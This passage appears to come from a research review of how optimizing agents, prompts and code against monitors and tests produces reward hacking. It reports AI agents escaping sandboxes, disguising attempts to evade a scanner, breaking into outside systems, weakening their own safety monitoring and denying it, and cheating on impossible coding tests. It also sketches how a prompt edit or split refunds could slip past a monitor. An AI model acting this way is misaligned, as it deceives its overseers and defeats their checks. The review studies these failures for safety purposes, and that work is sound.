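Scaffold edits can also bring modest gains that carry over to related tasks or a different model. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an optimizer spent four rounds editing a scaffold after watching an agent on three research tasks. The average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks, by 0.06 on related ones and by 0.03 with a different model, but did not clearly rise on unrelated tasks. Studies that report only the gain on the tasks used for the search are hard to interpret, and *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) notes that several recent scaffold-search papers report their final results on the same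 benchmark tasks they searched on.

### What a reader can find in the prompt

A clear advantage of text over weights is that people can read it. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested whether a reader could find reward hacking in an optimized prompt. They ran the GEPA optimizer and reinforcement learning in three environments with deliberately flawed rewards.

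In the first setting, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it. In the second, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. The reward favoured agreeing with users who had accepted AI advice uncritically and correcting those who hadn't. In the third, the model linked words into a chain and then criticised its own work. Admitting a weak link could lower its grade, so the reward favoured false confidence.

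When a GEPA prompt made a model exploit the reward often, the prompt described the exploit in a large majority of cases. In all three environments, models trained with reinforcement learning to cheat about as often mentioned the exploit less consistently in their reasoning. In the second environment, one GEPA prompt gave separate instructions for sceptical and trusting users, but the trained models' reasoning very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks on which a model can cheat without reasoning about it first, so the comparison favours prompts. Cheating that takes several steps of planning would probably appear more often in a model's reasoning.

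Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit and keep the rest. In general, the flawed reward and the rate of cheating fell, and performance on the intended task rose. The optimizer had found useful instructions along with the harmful ones, and an editor could separate them more directly than anyone can edit a model's weights.

Some of the edited prompts still caused cheating. One still contained the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which led the model to copy answers from hints that looked like grading code. Another still had a list of suggested jargon, including "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model kept supporting users' delusions with pseudoscience. Examples of bad behaviour could have the same effect even when the prompt didn't tell the model to imitate them. Cheating was still less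 common than with the full prompts, and Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could spot most of these remnants.

A more serious limit for deployers is that a prompt need not mention a behaviour the model already has. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out its self-criticism before any optimization, so the optimizer did not need to add an instruction to do so. The refund agent was also making unauthorised payments before the engineers made their edits. An edit that hides those payments from the monitor can therefore be a harmless-looking sentence about record-keeping, and someone reading the prompt will find no instruction to break the policy.

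The effect of an edit is also hard to predict from its text alone. In Wahi's production system, a language model reviewed each proposed edit before anyone tried it. It approved six edits that then lowered the measured pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues found that GEPA made a defective prompt worse, reducing accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 23.81% to 13.50%. They describe the path of such searches as uninterpretable. Engineers' records of their own searches are also patchy, and Singhal and colleagues cite a finding that practitioners left 78% of prompt changes undocumented.

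### How far each method moves an agent's behaviour

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares three ways to raise a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and editing the text it reads. The framework builds on *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which attributes reward hacking to three forces: a score leaves out part of the goal, optimization makes the score's errors more common, and the system and its evaluator keep adapting to each other. All three forces are present in the shop if it edits both the agent and the monitor.

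KL divergence, which developers use to limit drift during training, puts the three methods on one scale. If output i has probability p(i) before the change and q(i) after it, then:

KL = Σ q(i) ln(q(i) / p(i))

The sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as outputs that used to be rare become common. Suppose the refund agent states a policy ground for 10% of refunds, and one added sentence raises this to 95%. Looking only at whether the agent states a ground, the divergence is:

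0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.90) ≈ 1.99

Any other changes in the agent's behaviour could only increase this.

There is a general limit for best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs. Let u be the share of the model's usual outputs that score below a given output. Without selection, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n outputs has a high u, with probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln u is −1/n. Putting this density into the formula for KL divergence gives:

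KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The two sides are equal if no two outputs have the same score, and ties can only reduce the divergence. Wahi credits the bound to Beirami and colleagues (2025). For n = 20 the bound is about 2.05, so the one-sentence edit moves the agent almost as far as choosing the best of 20 outputs every time.

A limit on KL divergence also limits how much further a score can drift from true quality. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, a change with divergence KL can raise the average error by at most M√(KL/2). This bound is 0.31M for the best of two outputs. For the best of 20, it is slightly more than M and adds no constraint, because the average error can't change by more than M anyway.

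These limits don't apply to engineers' edits. If an engineer writes 20 independent drafts of a prompt and keeps the one with the fewest flags, the best-of-20 bound covers the choice among drafts but not how far the drafts are from the original prompt. A rule that allows only two edits per release doesn't limit KL divergence either, since two short sentences can change the agent's behaviour in every session.

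### Where the scoring flaw lies

The direction of a change matters as well as its distance, because a change can move a system towards the scorer's errors or away from them. Wahi illustrates this with an invented system that has five possible outputs, scored by two versions of a scorer. The first version overrates two rare outputs, d and e, and the second overrates a, which is poor but common.

| Output | How often it appears | True quality | Score, flaw in rare outputs | Score, flaw in a common output |
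|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi represents each method by a simple rule for changing the probabilities. Weight training can shift them in any pattern. It multiplies each one by e^(λ × score), with λ up to 20, then rescales them to sum to 1. Prompt editing can shift them only along one line, from a towards e or back, and only by a limited amount. Selection returns the best of n outputs. The next table gives the average true quality at various settings. Wahi reports some of these averages, and the others are calculated from the same inputs.

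| Method | Flaw in rare outputs | Flaw in a common output |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weight training, strongest setting | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Prompt editing, strongest setting | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Best of 20 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best of 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Prompt editing does better than weight training when the flaw is in rare outputs, because its limited reach keeps it from concentrating on e, but worse when the flaw is in a common output. Selecting the best of 20 draws is almost as good as prompt editing in the first case and the worst of the three methods in the second. The ranking also depends on how strongly each method optimizes. With 4,096 draws instead of 20, selection does worst in both cases.

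The prompt edit that ruins quality has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the original system, compared with 1.22 for the edit that raises quality to 0.60.

When the flaw is in rare outputs, moderate optimization raises true quality before further optimization lowers it. Quality reaches 0.67 with weight training and 0.68 with selection from eight draws. When the flaw is in a common output, both methods lower quality from the start.

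Wahi's example shows that no method is safest against every flaw. If only an elaborate disguise that the agent almost never produces can fool the shop's monitor, a handful of edits will probably not find it. But if the monitor already accepts something the agent does every day, such as quoting the customer's claim as grounds for a refund, one edit that encourages the habit may be enough to fool it. Wahi doesn't offer the example as evidence about actual models, and real prompts don't shift probabilities along a single line.

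### A few large edits against many small steps

Gradient training searches more widely than people do. It can reinforce a strategy nobody has thought of or could describe, as long as the model sometimes uses it. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. They suggest that some strategies may be hard to express in language, and that a few large revisions may find less than many small steps. A team making 20 edits by hand has even less chance of finding an obscure weakness in a monitor.

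A few edits can still amount to a lot of optimization. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, PrefPO reached 90% of its final success rate within five of its 15 rounds. Each round used written feedback, so the optimizer didn't have to find the judge's criteria by trial and error. Engineers who read the reasons for each flag may likewise need only a few rounds to learn what a monitor won't flag.

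During training, cheating may build up over hundreds of steps, which gives developers a chance to notice it if they measure the behaviour independently. A large prompt edit can change the agent's behaviour in a single release, so the team may not get that chance. But the team knows which edit it made and can reverse it within minutes, whereas a developer can't easily remove one habit from a trained model.

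The engineer's judgement is probably the strongest protection, but it works better against some edits than others. Almost anyone who read the winning prompts in Wahi's study would have rejected the empty rubric, and a lawyer would have put back the tax rules. The stock vocabulary is a harder case, because a manager might well ask for clear and consistent explanations. Human review may therefore remove the crude ways of satisfying a monitor and leave the ones that look like good practice. None of these experiments gave engineers the final say over each edit, so how much their judgement helps is still unmeasured.

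## What is known about deployers' responses to monitor flags

Engineers at a company that runs agents have the final say over each edit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case in which the company paused its staff's access to an agent that had misbehaved, changed the agent and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

### OpenAI's pause and repair of a long-running agent

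The agent ran on an unreleased OpenAI model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. A limited group of staff used the agent while OpenAI monitored it.

When this model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. In one task it got out of its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and posted its results on a public site, although its instructions were to post them only internally. In another, a scanner blocked its attempt to obtain other systems' private answers, and the model disguised its next attempt so the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

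OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed this behaviour. After monitoring revealed it, the company paused access and made the first four changes listed in the table. It made the fifth after restoring access.

| Change | What it alters | Effect on flags if it works |
|---|---|---|
| New evaluations built from the incidents | The test | None directly |
| Further training, including practice at remembering instructions over long sessions | The agent | Fewer, because the agent does fewer unwanted things |
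| A monitor that reads the whole trajectory (the full sequence of actions) and can pause the session | The monitor | More, because it recognises harmful sequences made of harmless-looking steps |
| Better ways for users to inspect sessions and see when the monitor stepped in | The monitor, since users now review more | More problems reported by people |
| Continued tuning to reduce unnecessary interruptions | The monitor | Fewer, ideally only false alarms |

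The trajectory monitor can detect violations that are visible only when several actions are read together. For example, the refund agent could split an unauthorised $600 refund into four payments of $150, each below the $200 limit above which a manager must approve a refund.

Some of these changes should raise the number of flags and others should lower it, so the count after redeployment is weak evidence of whether the agent improved. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying earlier cases.

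### What the replay tested

With the new safeguards in place, OpenAI reran a small set of the internal environments in which the agent had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity.

The replay was a sensible check that the safeguards work on known failures, but it used the same group of failures that had prompted the repairs, so it wasn't a held-out check. It also included only environments where somebody had already noticed a problem.

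OpenAI adds that a replayed agent won't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, because runs vary at random and the company couldn't rebuild every environment perfectly. This makes a fall in unwanted actions hard to interpret. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 30% of its runs in each of 20 environments, and engineers replay all 20 because they once saw it misbehave there. About 14 of the replays will be clean even if the engineers have changed nothing. OpenAI avoided this problem by reporting how well the safeguards caught unwanted actions rather than how many the agent took, but it gave no numbers.

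A small replay can't rule out serious misses either. If the agent had taken 20 unwanted actions and the safeguards had missed no serious ones, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

The severity ratings also depend on judgement. In one miss that OpenAI rated low-severity, the agent issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the agent explored running machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. These misses rate lower when judged by the damage done than by what the agent attempted, partly because of luck.

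OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since redeployment began. This is only mildly reassuring, because if serious circumventions happened once every two weeks on average and the company detected half of them, it would still have a 37% chance of detecting none in four weeks.

### Whether the repairs removed the cause

OpenAI claims that improving the agent's results on its new evaluations, which were derived from real incidents, led to safer behaviour in production. If so, the improvement carried over from known failures to new work, as in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments with a held-out benchmark. But OpenAI changed the agent, the monitor and the users' controls during the same pause, and it doesn't give a rate of harm before or after. "Safer" could mean that the agent tried fewer unwanted actions or that the safeguards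 stopped more of them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the agent and for its candour, but argued that its fixes mostly caught the agent's attempts to get round restrictions. They left the main problem in place, in Mowshowitz's view, because the agent still put finishing its task ahead of its instructions and the user's evident wishes. Mowshowitz thinks that gradual deployment can work if a company uses it to find the underlying problem, but that patching one marginal failure after another will create danger when models are more capable. Mowshowitz suggested that the right response might even be to restart training, but conceded that this is currently an unreasonable demand.

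The published incidents give this objection some support. Poor memory for instructions might explain why the agent posted its results publicly, since the benchmark's own instructions told it to. It can't explain the disguised attempt, because the agent said in its reasoning and to the user that it was getting round the scanner. But OpenAI offered memory training as only one example of its work on the agent's behaviour, so the repair may have addressed more than Mowshowitz assumed. Counting how often the agent tried to get round restrictions before and after the training, including attempts that the safeguards blocked, would settle this.

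A separate incident that summer is a clearer example of a patch that did not fix the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that, during training and testing, found unauthorised ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Early in July their activity brought down an internal software service. The security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8 the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

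A team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know how significant it was. The later investigation found that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating and that many of the evaluation tasks may have been impossible for the agents, and the July repairs could not have removed either cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. As long as the agents kept working on tasks they couldn't solve, they had a reason to look for a way around them.

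The incident also shows how long serious behaviour can go unnoticed. Agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, after a security alert the day before. It published its account of the paused agent that same day. The two accounts are compatible, because the cybersecurity evaluations ran with reduced safeguards and OpenAI doesn't identify the model behind the intrusion as the one it had paused. But a few weeks without an observed problem are less reassuring when an intrusion can continue for more than a week before anyone traces it.

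OpenAI then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed large training runs and sped up its alignment training work. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning for models intended for release, separate from the earlier pause in staff access. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) still thought the company was wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic, meaning an ordinary engineering problem.

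The company also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its production guardrails would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This claim may well be true, but like the replay, it concerns a case whose details the company already knew.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI

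In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its most capable models were reviewing 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, and that it sent the more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a layered system in which probes read the model's internal activity, a second model reviews its behaviour, and automated investigators examine suspicious cases before people respond. The company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

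OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. The audits are especially useful because they can find behaviour that no earlier flag revealed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a study for the outside evaluation group METR, found gaps in OpenAI's coverage as of July. METR (2026) had earlier found vulnerabilities at Anthropic, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

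In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened its safety monitoring. One agent denied doing so when the user asked. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that neither case received the company's highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately.

OpenAI responded by specifically instructing the model that reviews its coding agents to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of work its agents launch, and to shut down work that doesn't meet this requirement.

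OpenAI made the first change without knowing why the agents had tried to evade monitoring. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a tendency to evade monitoring in particular. The new instructions could stop further attempts in either case. But if the agents have that tendency, they may find a way to evade monitoring that the reviewer doesn't recognise, and a drop in flags would then be misleading. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI plans to compare the agents' behaviour in matched situations, rerun them from the same point and examine their internal activity.

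### How Claude Code users change their settings

Most deployers don't have research teams to investigate a flag. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code give some idea of how software developers respond when an agent keeps interrupting them to ask for permission.

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. A plan is probably easier to judge than a single command, and users may see dozens or hundreds of commands a day. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

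Unlike a monitor's flag, a permission request appears because nobody has approved that kind of command in advance, whether or not the command looks harmful. Most of the 97% may therefore be correct decisions. The figures are better evidence of how people react to frequent interruptions than of how they treat a warning that is often right.

Many users respond by removing the interruptions. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point either bypassed permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). Some users write very broad permission rules. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

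So a developer who only wants to stop being asked about one Python script can exempt almost anything the agent might do. Claude Code also has a command that can help users find narrower exemptions. It searches past sessions for harmless actions that caused repeated prompts and suggests which to allow.

The classifier that can replace these prompts has lists of trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions, which deployers can edit. The default settings include more than 20 rules for blocking actions, and Anthropic recommends starting from the defaults and changing them as needed.

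Anthropic restricts some of the changes deployers can make. When the classifier is on, Claude Code sets aside the broadest permission rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The classifier is also designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside system, even if the user asks. Administrators can choose one mode for a whole organisation. Anthropic's usage figures cover permission rules but not edits to the classifier's lists, so they don't show whether deployers loosen those lists after false alarms.

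Even a steady rate of blocked actions can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one action that the classifier blocked, and presents this as evidence that it does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But at the classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, if each session had 26 checked actions and the errors were independent, false alarms alone would affect:

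1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10% of sessions

Gusto's figure is therefore compatible with a classifier that stops many harmful actions and with one that stops almost none.

### Whether anyone has measured the harm

None of these accounts measures whether the edits deployers make after flags reduce actual harm. OpenAI says behaviour in production became safer but gives no rate. Pan and colleagues' survey and Lee and Kahng's interviews cover how teams build and test their systems, not how much harm those systems do before and after an edit.

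Anthropic compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier.

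These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the two groups could differ in how often sessions are flagged. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of every 10,000 with the classifier, there would be about six seriously harmful sessions in the first group and seven in the second, and the classifier's apparent advantage would disappear. The flag rate could also be lower with the classifier, which would make its advantage larger. Users chose which mode to work in, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is between two ways of approving actions, and doesn't show what happens when a deployer edits an agent in response to a flag.

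Anthropic also tested a repair to the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that the classifier had missed. Anthropic's main repair was to give the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the repaired classifier on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

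Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the original 12% also held for 1,000 unseen attacks, the changes would work out as follows:

- missed before the repair: 120
- newly caught: about 60
- newly missed: 2% of 880, or about 18
- missed after the repair: 120 − 60 + 18 = 78

The result on unseen attacks is good evidence that the repair did more than fit the examples Anthropic had received, but it measures the classifier's misses rather than an agent's behavior. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

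The classifier tended to interpret a user's approval too broadly, which caused most of the real misses Anthropic examined. Anthropic had less success fixing this problem. It tried rewriting the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

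## How software comes to pass its tests without being correct

Software developers have worked in a similar loop for decades. They change some code, run automated tests, and often stop once every test passes. This loop is easier to study than the refund shop's because researchers can read the finished code and run further tests on it. They have found that people, simple search programs and AI agents all sometimes produce code that passes its tests but is still wrong.

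### What a passing test guarantees

A test runs code on one input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose the shop needs a function that takes the number of days since delivery and the refund amount, and returns "pay", "refuse" or "ask a manager". The policy still allows no refunds after 30 days and requires a manager's approval above $200. The developer can see the first three tests in the table but not the fourth.

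| Days since delivery | Amount | Right answer | Function with stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 | Pay | Pay |
| 45 | $50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10 | $500 | Ask a manager | Ask a manager |
| 31 | $80 | Refuse | Pay |

The function in the last column looks up its answer in a list of three stored answers and returns "pay" for every other input. It passes the three visible tests and fails the fourth. A developer who typed 40 instead of 30 for the time limit would get the same four results through an honest mistake.

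A test suite is therefore only a partial specification. With delivery times from 0 to 99 days and whole-dollar amounts up to $1,000, there are 100,000 possible inputs. Three tests fix the correct output for three of them, which leaves 3^99,997 functions that would pass, and only one follows the policy on every input. The fourth test rules out two-thirds of these functions.

A developer who knows the policy will usually write the right function even if a wrong one would pass the tests. A program that chooses edits only by their test results does not favor the right function over a wrong one that also passes. An AI coding agent can read both the policy and the tests, so it could write the right function or one that merely passes.

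### Rerunning tests until they pass

Many teams use continuous integration, a system that builds the software and runs its tests whenever a developer proposes a change. Some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on the same code, perhaps because a server sometimes responds slowly. A developer who suspects a false alarm can rerun the build without changing anything.

Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues recorded 3.29 million builds on a popular integration service over ten weeks for *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020). Developers restarted at least 1.72% of all builds, and roughly 5% of those that had failed or ended in an error. Nearly half of the restarts succeeded, according to *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026). Restarting a build erased its first result, so Durieux and colleagues had to collect the data live.

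Reruns were much more common in OpenStack, a large open-source project for cloud computing. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 66,932 code reviews, of which 41,868 included a failed build. In 55% of those, developers reran a failed build without changing the code, against the project's guidelines. The build eventually passed for 42% of the versions they reran.

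Maipradit and colleagues count a rerun as justified if the build passes on the first retry. That rule is reasonable for measuring wasted computing time, but a passing retry doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a change that introduces an intermittent fault can also fail once and then pass. For the other 58% of versions, at least one build was still failing after the last rerun, so rerunning did not get them past the tests.

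Some projects automatically rerun failing tests. Chromium, the open-source browser project that Google leads, reruns a failing test up to five times and lets the build pass if any rerun succeeds. A fault that makes a test fail half the time would get through this check 98% of the time.

In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) studied 10,000 Chromium builds. They counted a fault only if its test failed every rerun, so their figures leave out intermittent faults. Tests that were flaky at other times still revealed more than a third of the faults they counted. A developer who has learned to ignore a flaky test may therefore miss a real fault.

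Haben and colleagues also tried software that predicts which tests are flaky. Its predictions were right 99.2% of the time, yet it would have dismissed 76.2% of the failures that real faults had caused. Both figures can be true because flaky failures greatly outnumber failures caused by real faults. Reducing false alarms doesn't always hide so many faults, though. Haben and colleagues cite a system at Apple that cut flakiness by 44% and lost less than 1% of fault detection.

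### Disabling tests and silencing warnings

Developers can also turn off a failing test, sometimes for good reasons. *Unit Testing, Model Validation, and Biological Simulation* (2015) describes how OpenWorm, an open-source simulation project, writes tests for data it has not yet added. The project skips those tests until the data arrive, because the tests would fail without them.

A less clear case comes from a simulated exchange in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), in which a release owner asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve disabling a failing test so that the team could ship on time. The model refused because that would have switched off every check in the suite. It then approved removing only the failing check. That check was faulty, so removing it would have harmed no users, but the model's instructions forbade any change to the tests. Neither example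 shows how often developers disable tests to release defective software.

The evidence on warnings is better. Static analysers read code without running it and warn about possible faults, and developers can silence a warning with a comment in the code. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 such suppressions in 46 open-source Python projects. *Quieting the Static* (2023) found that Java projects typically silence only a small portion of the kinds of bug their analysers look for.

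Hu and colleagues gathered developers' reasons for suppressing several hundred warnings, and in 34% of cases the reason was that the warning was a false alarm. However, more than half of the sample came from student projects, where students had to justify every warning they left unfixed. In the Python projects alone, about 31% of the warnings were explained as false alarms. For another 49%, the developers agreed with the warning but chose not to act on it, mostly because they preferred their own coding conventions. These Python figures are rough, since they cover 206 warnings from only 33 sets of changes.

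In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues examined closely, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer silenced any warnings. This doesn't mean that developers had fixed all the underlying problems. For example, 99 of the 952 had stopped working because the analyser's developers had renamed a check.

An old suppression can also hide new warnings. Hu and colleagues found 59 such cases among 1,537 suppression histories, with at least 184 new warnings hidden. One suppression initially covered three warnings in a file and later hid 56 more. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person edited the file when the suppression was added and another when the new warnings appeared, so the second person may not have known about the suppression. Many silenced warnings concern style, and Hu and colleagues didn't establish how many of the hidden ones pointed to real defects.

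The shop would run the same risk if it exempted a group of customers from monitoring after repeated false alarms. Unless someone removed the exemption, it would also hide any unauthorised payments the agent later made to those customers. Software companies have begun to build tools for this problem. *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression* (Joelsson, 2025) discusses a change to the Java compiler that would report suppressions that no longer silence anything. Microsoft (2025) improved how its C++ analysis tool tracks suppressions and records the reasons for them.

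### Programs that search for a passing patch

Automated program repair searches for patches without a developer's judgement. A repair tool takes a faulty program and its tests, generates many small edits, and accepts a patch once the program passes every test. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, deletes pieces of code or copies them from elsewhere in the program, then recombines the versions that pass the most tests.

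In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches that three such systems had reportedly produced. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output on every test, and correct if the patch removes the defect.

| Tool | Defects reportedly fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
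|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

The first drop, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, came from errors in the test scripts. Some scripts checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error and did not check its output. The second drop, from 18 to 2, came from gaps in the tests themselves.

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) gives a failure rate of 92% to 98% for these tools. That range fits the table only if it includes defects for which the tool found no plausible patch. Among defects with a plausible patch, 80% to 89% had no correct one. The paper also cites rates of 73% to 81% from a later study on two other sets of programs.

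Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single edit that deleted functionality. Some of these deletions introduced security vulnerabilities. If one test exposes a fault in a feature and no other test covers that feature, deleting the feature makes the whole suite pass. Similarly, an engineer could eliminate every flag on late refunds by removing the agent's refund tool.

To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many of each as any of the three more elaborate tools.

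GenProg makes random edits to a program and keeps those that score well on the tests. This produced patches that passed the tests but left the program wrong, even though GenProg has no weights to train and no intention to deceive. An engineer who rewords a prompt at random until the monitor stops raising flags is running a similar search.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, checked patches from automated repair tools against tests that the tools had not used. They collected 998 faulty versions of short programs written by students in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated by software from a model solution. GenProg and RSRepair (called TrpAutoRepair in the study) searched for patches that passed the instructor's tests. The median patch that passed all the instructor's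 tests passed only 75% of the generated ones.

When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break working behaviour than to repair faulty behaviour. This is relevant to deployed agents, which usually handle nearly all their sessions correctly before engineers edit them.

### Coding agents and tests they cannot pass honestly

A coding agent has more information than GenProg because it can read the program's specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether agents follow the specification when a test contradicts it. The researchers changed the tests in existing programming tasks so that no correct solution could pass. Any pass therefore means the agent violated the specification, and nobody has to judge individual cases.

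The tasks came from two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which uses real faults in large software projects, and LiveCodeBench, which uses self-contained programming puzzles. GPT-5 had instructions to stop and report faulty tests. When one expected answer was wrong, it cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles.

Newer models still cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on the impossible puzzles. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Among these models, cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

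Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, partly because an agent that can't see a wrong expected answer will rarely match it. But the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. With read-only access, they solved about as many of those tasks as with full access. They could no longer cheat by editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main method, but they could still cheat in their solutions.

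Changes to the instructions sometimes had a large effect too.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, puzzles with contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench with contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench with contradictory tests | 54% | 9% |
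| An option to stop and call a person | o3, SWE-bench with contradictory tests | 49% | 12% |
| One added sentence | Sonnet 5.5, puzzles with one wrong test | 37% | 2% to 13% |

The last row covers four sentences that Ghosh tried on the same 60 puzzles. Telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for the tests cut the number of cheats from 22 to 1. Telling it that an AI reviewer would read the transcript cut the number to 8, and it still passed 29 of 30 unaltered puzzles.

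These reductions are in cheating itself, not only in flags, so they are good evidence that an engineer can change an agent's behaviour by editing its prompt. However, the stricter wording that almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on puzzles had only a small effect on SWE-bench, which is a reason for caution. The option to stop also helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the two OpenAI models.

Repeated feedback increased both honest and dishonest passes. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate of the models Zhong and colleagues tested from 80% to 83% on solvable SWE-bench tasks, and their average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on tasks with contradictory tests. Ghosh found little sign that agents cheat more as failures accumulate. The number of earlier failed runs predicted cheating no better than chance, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case into its first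 solution, before running any test.

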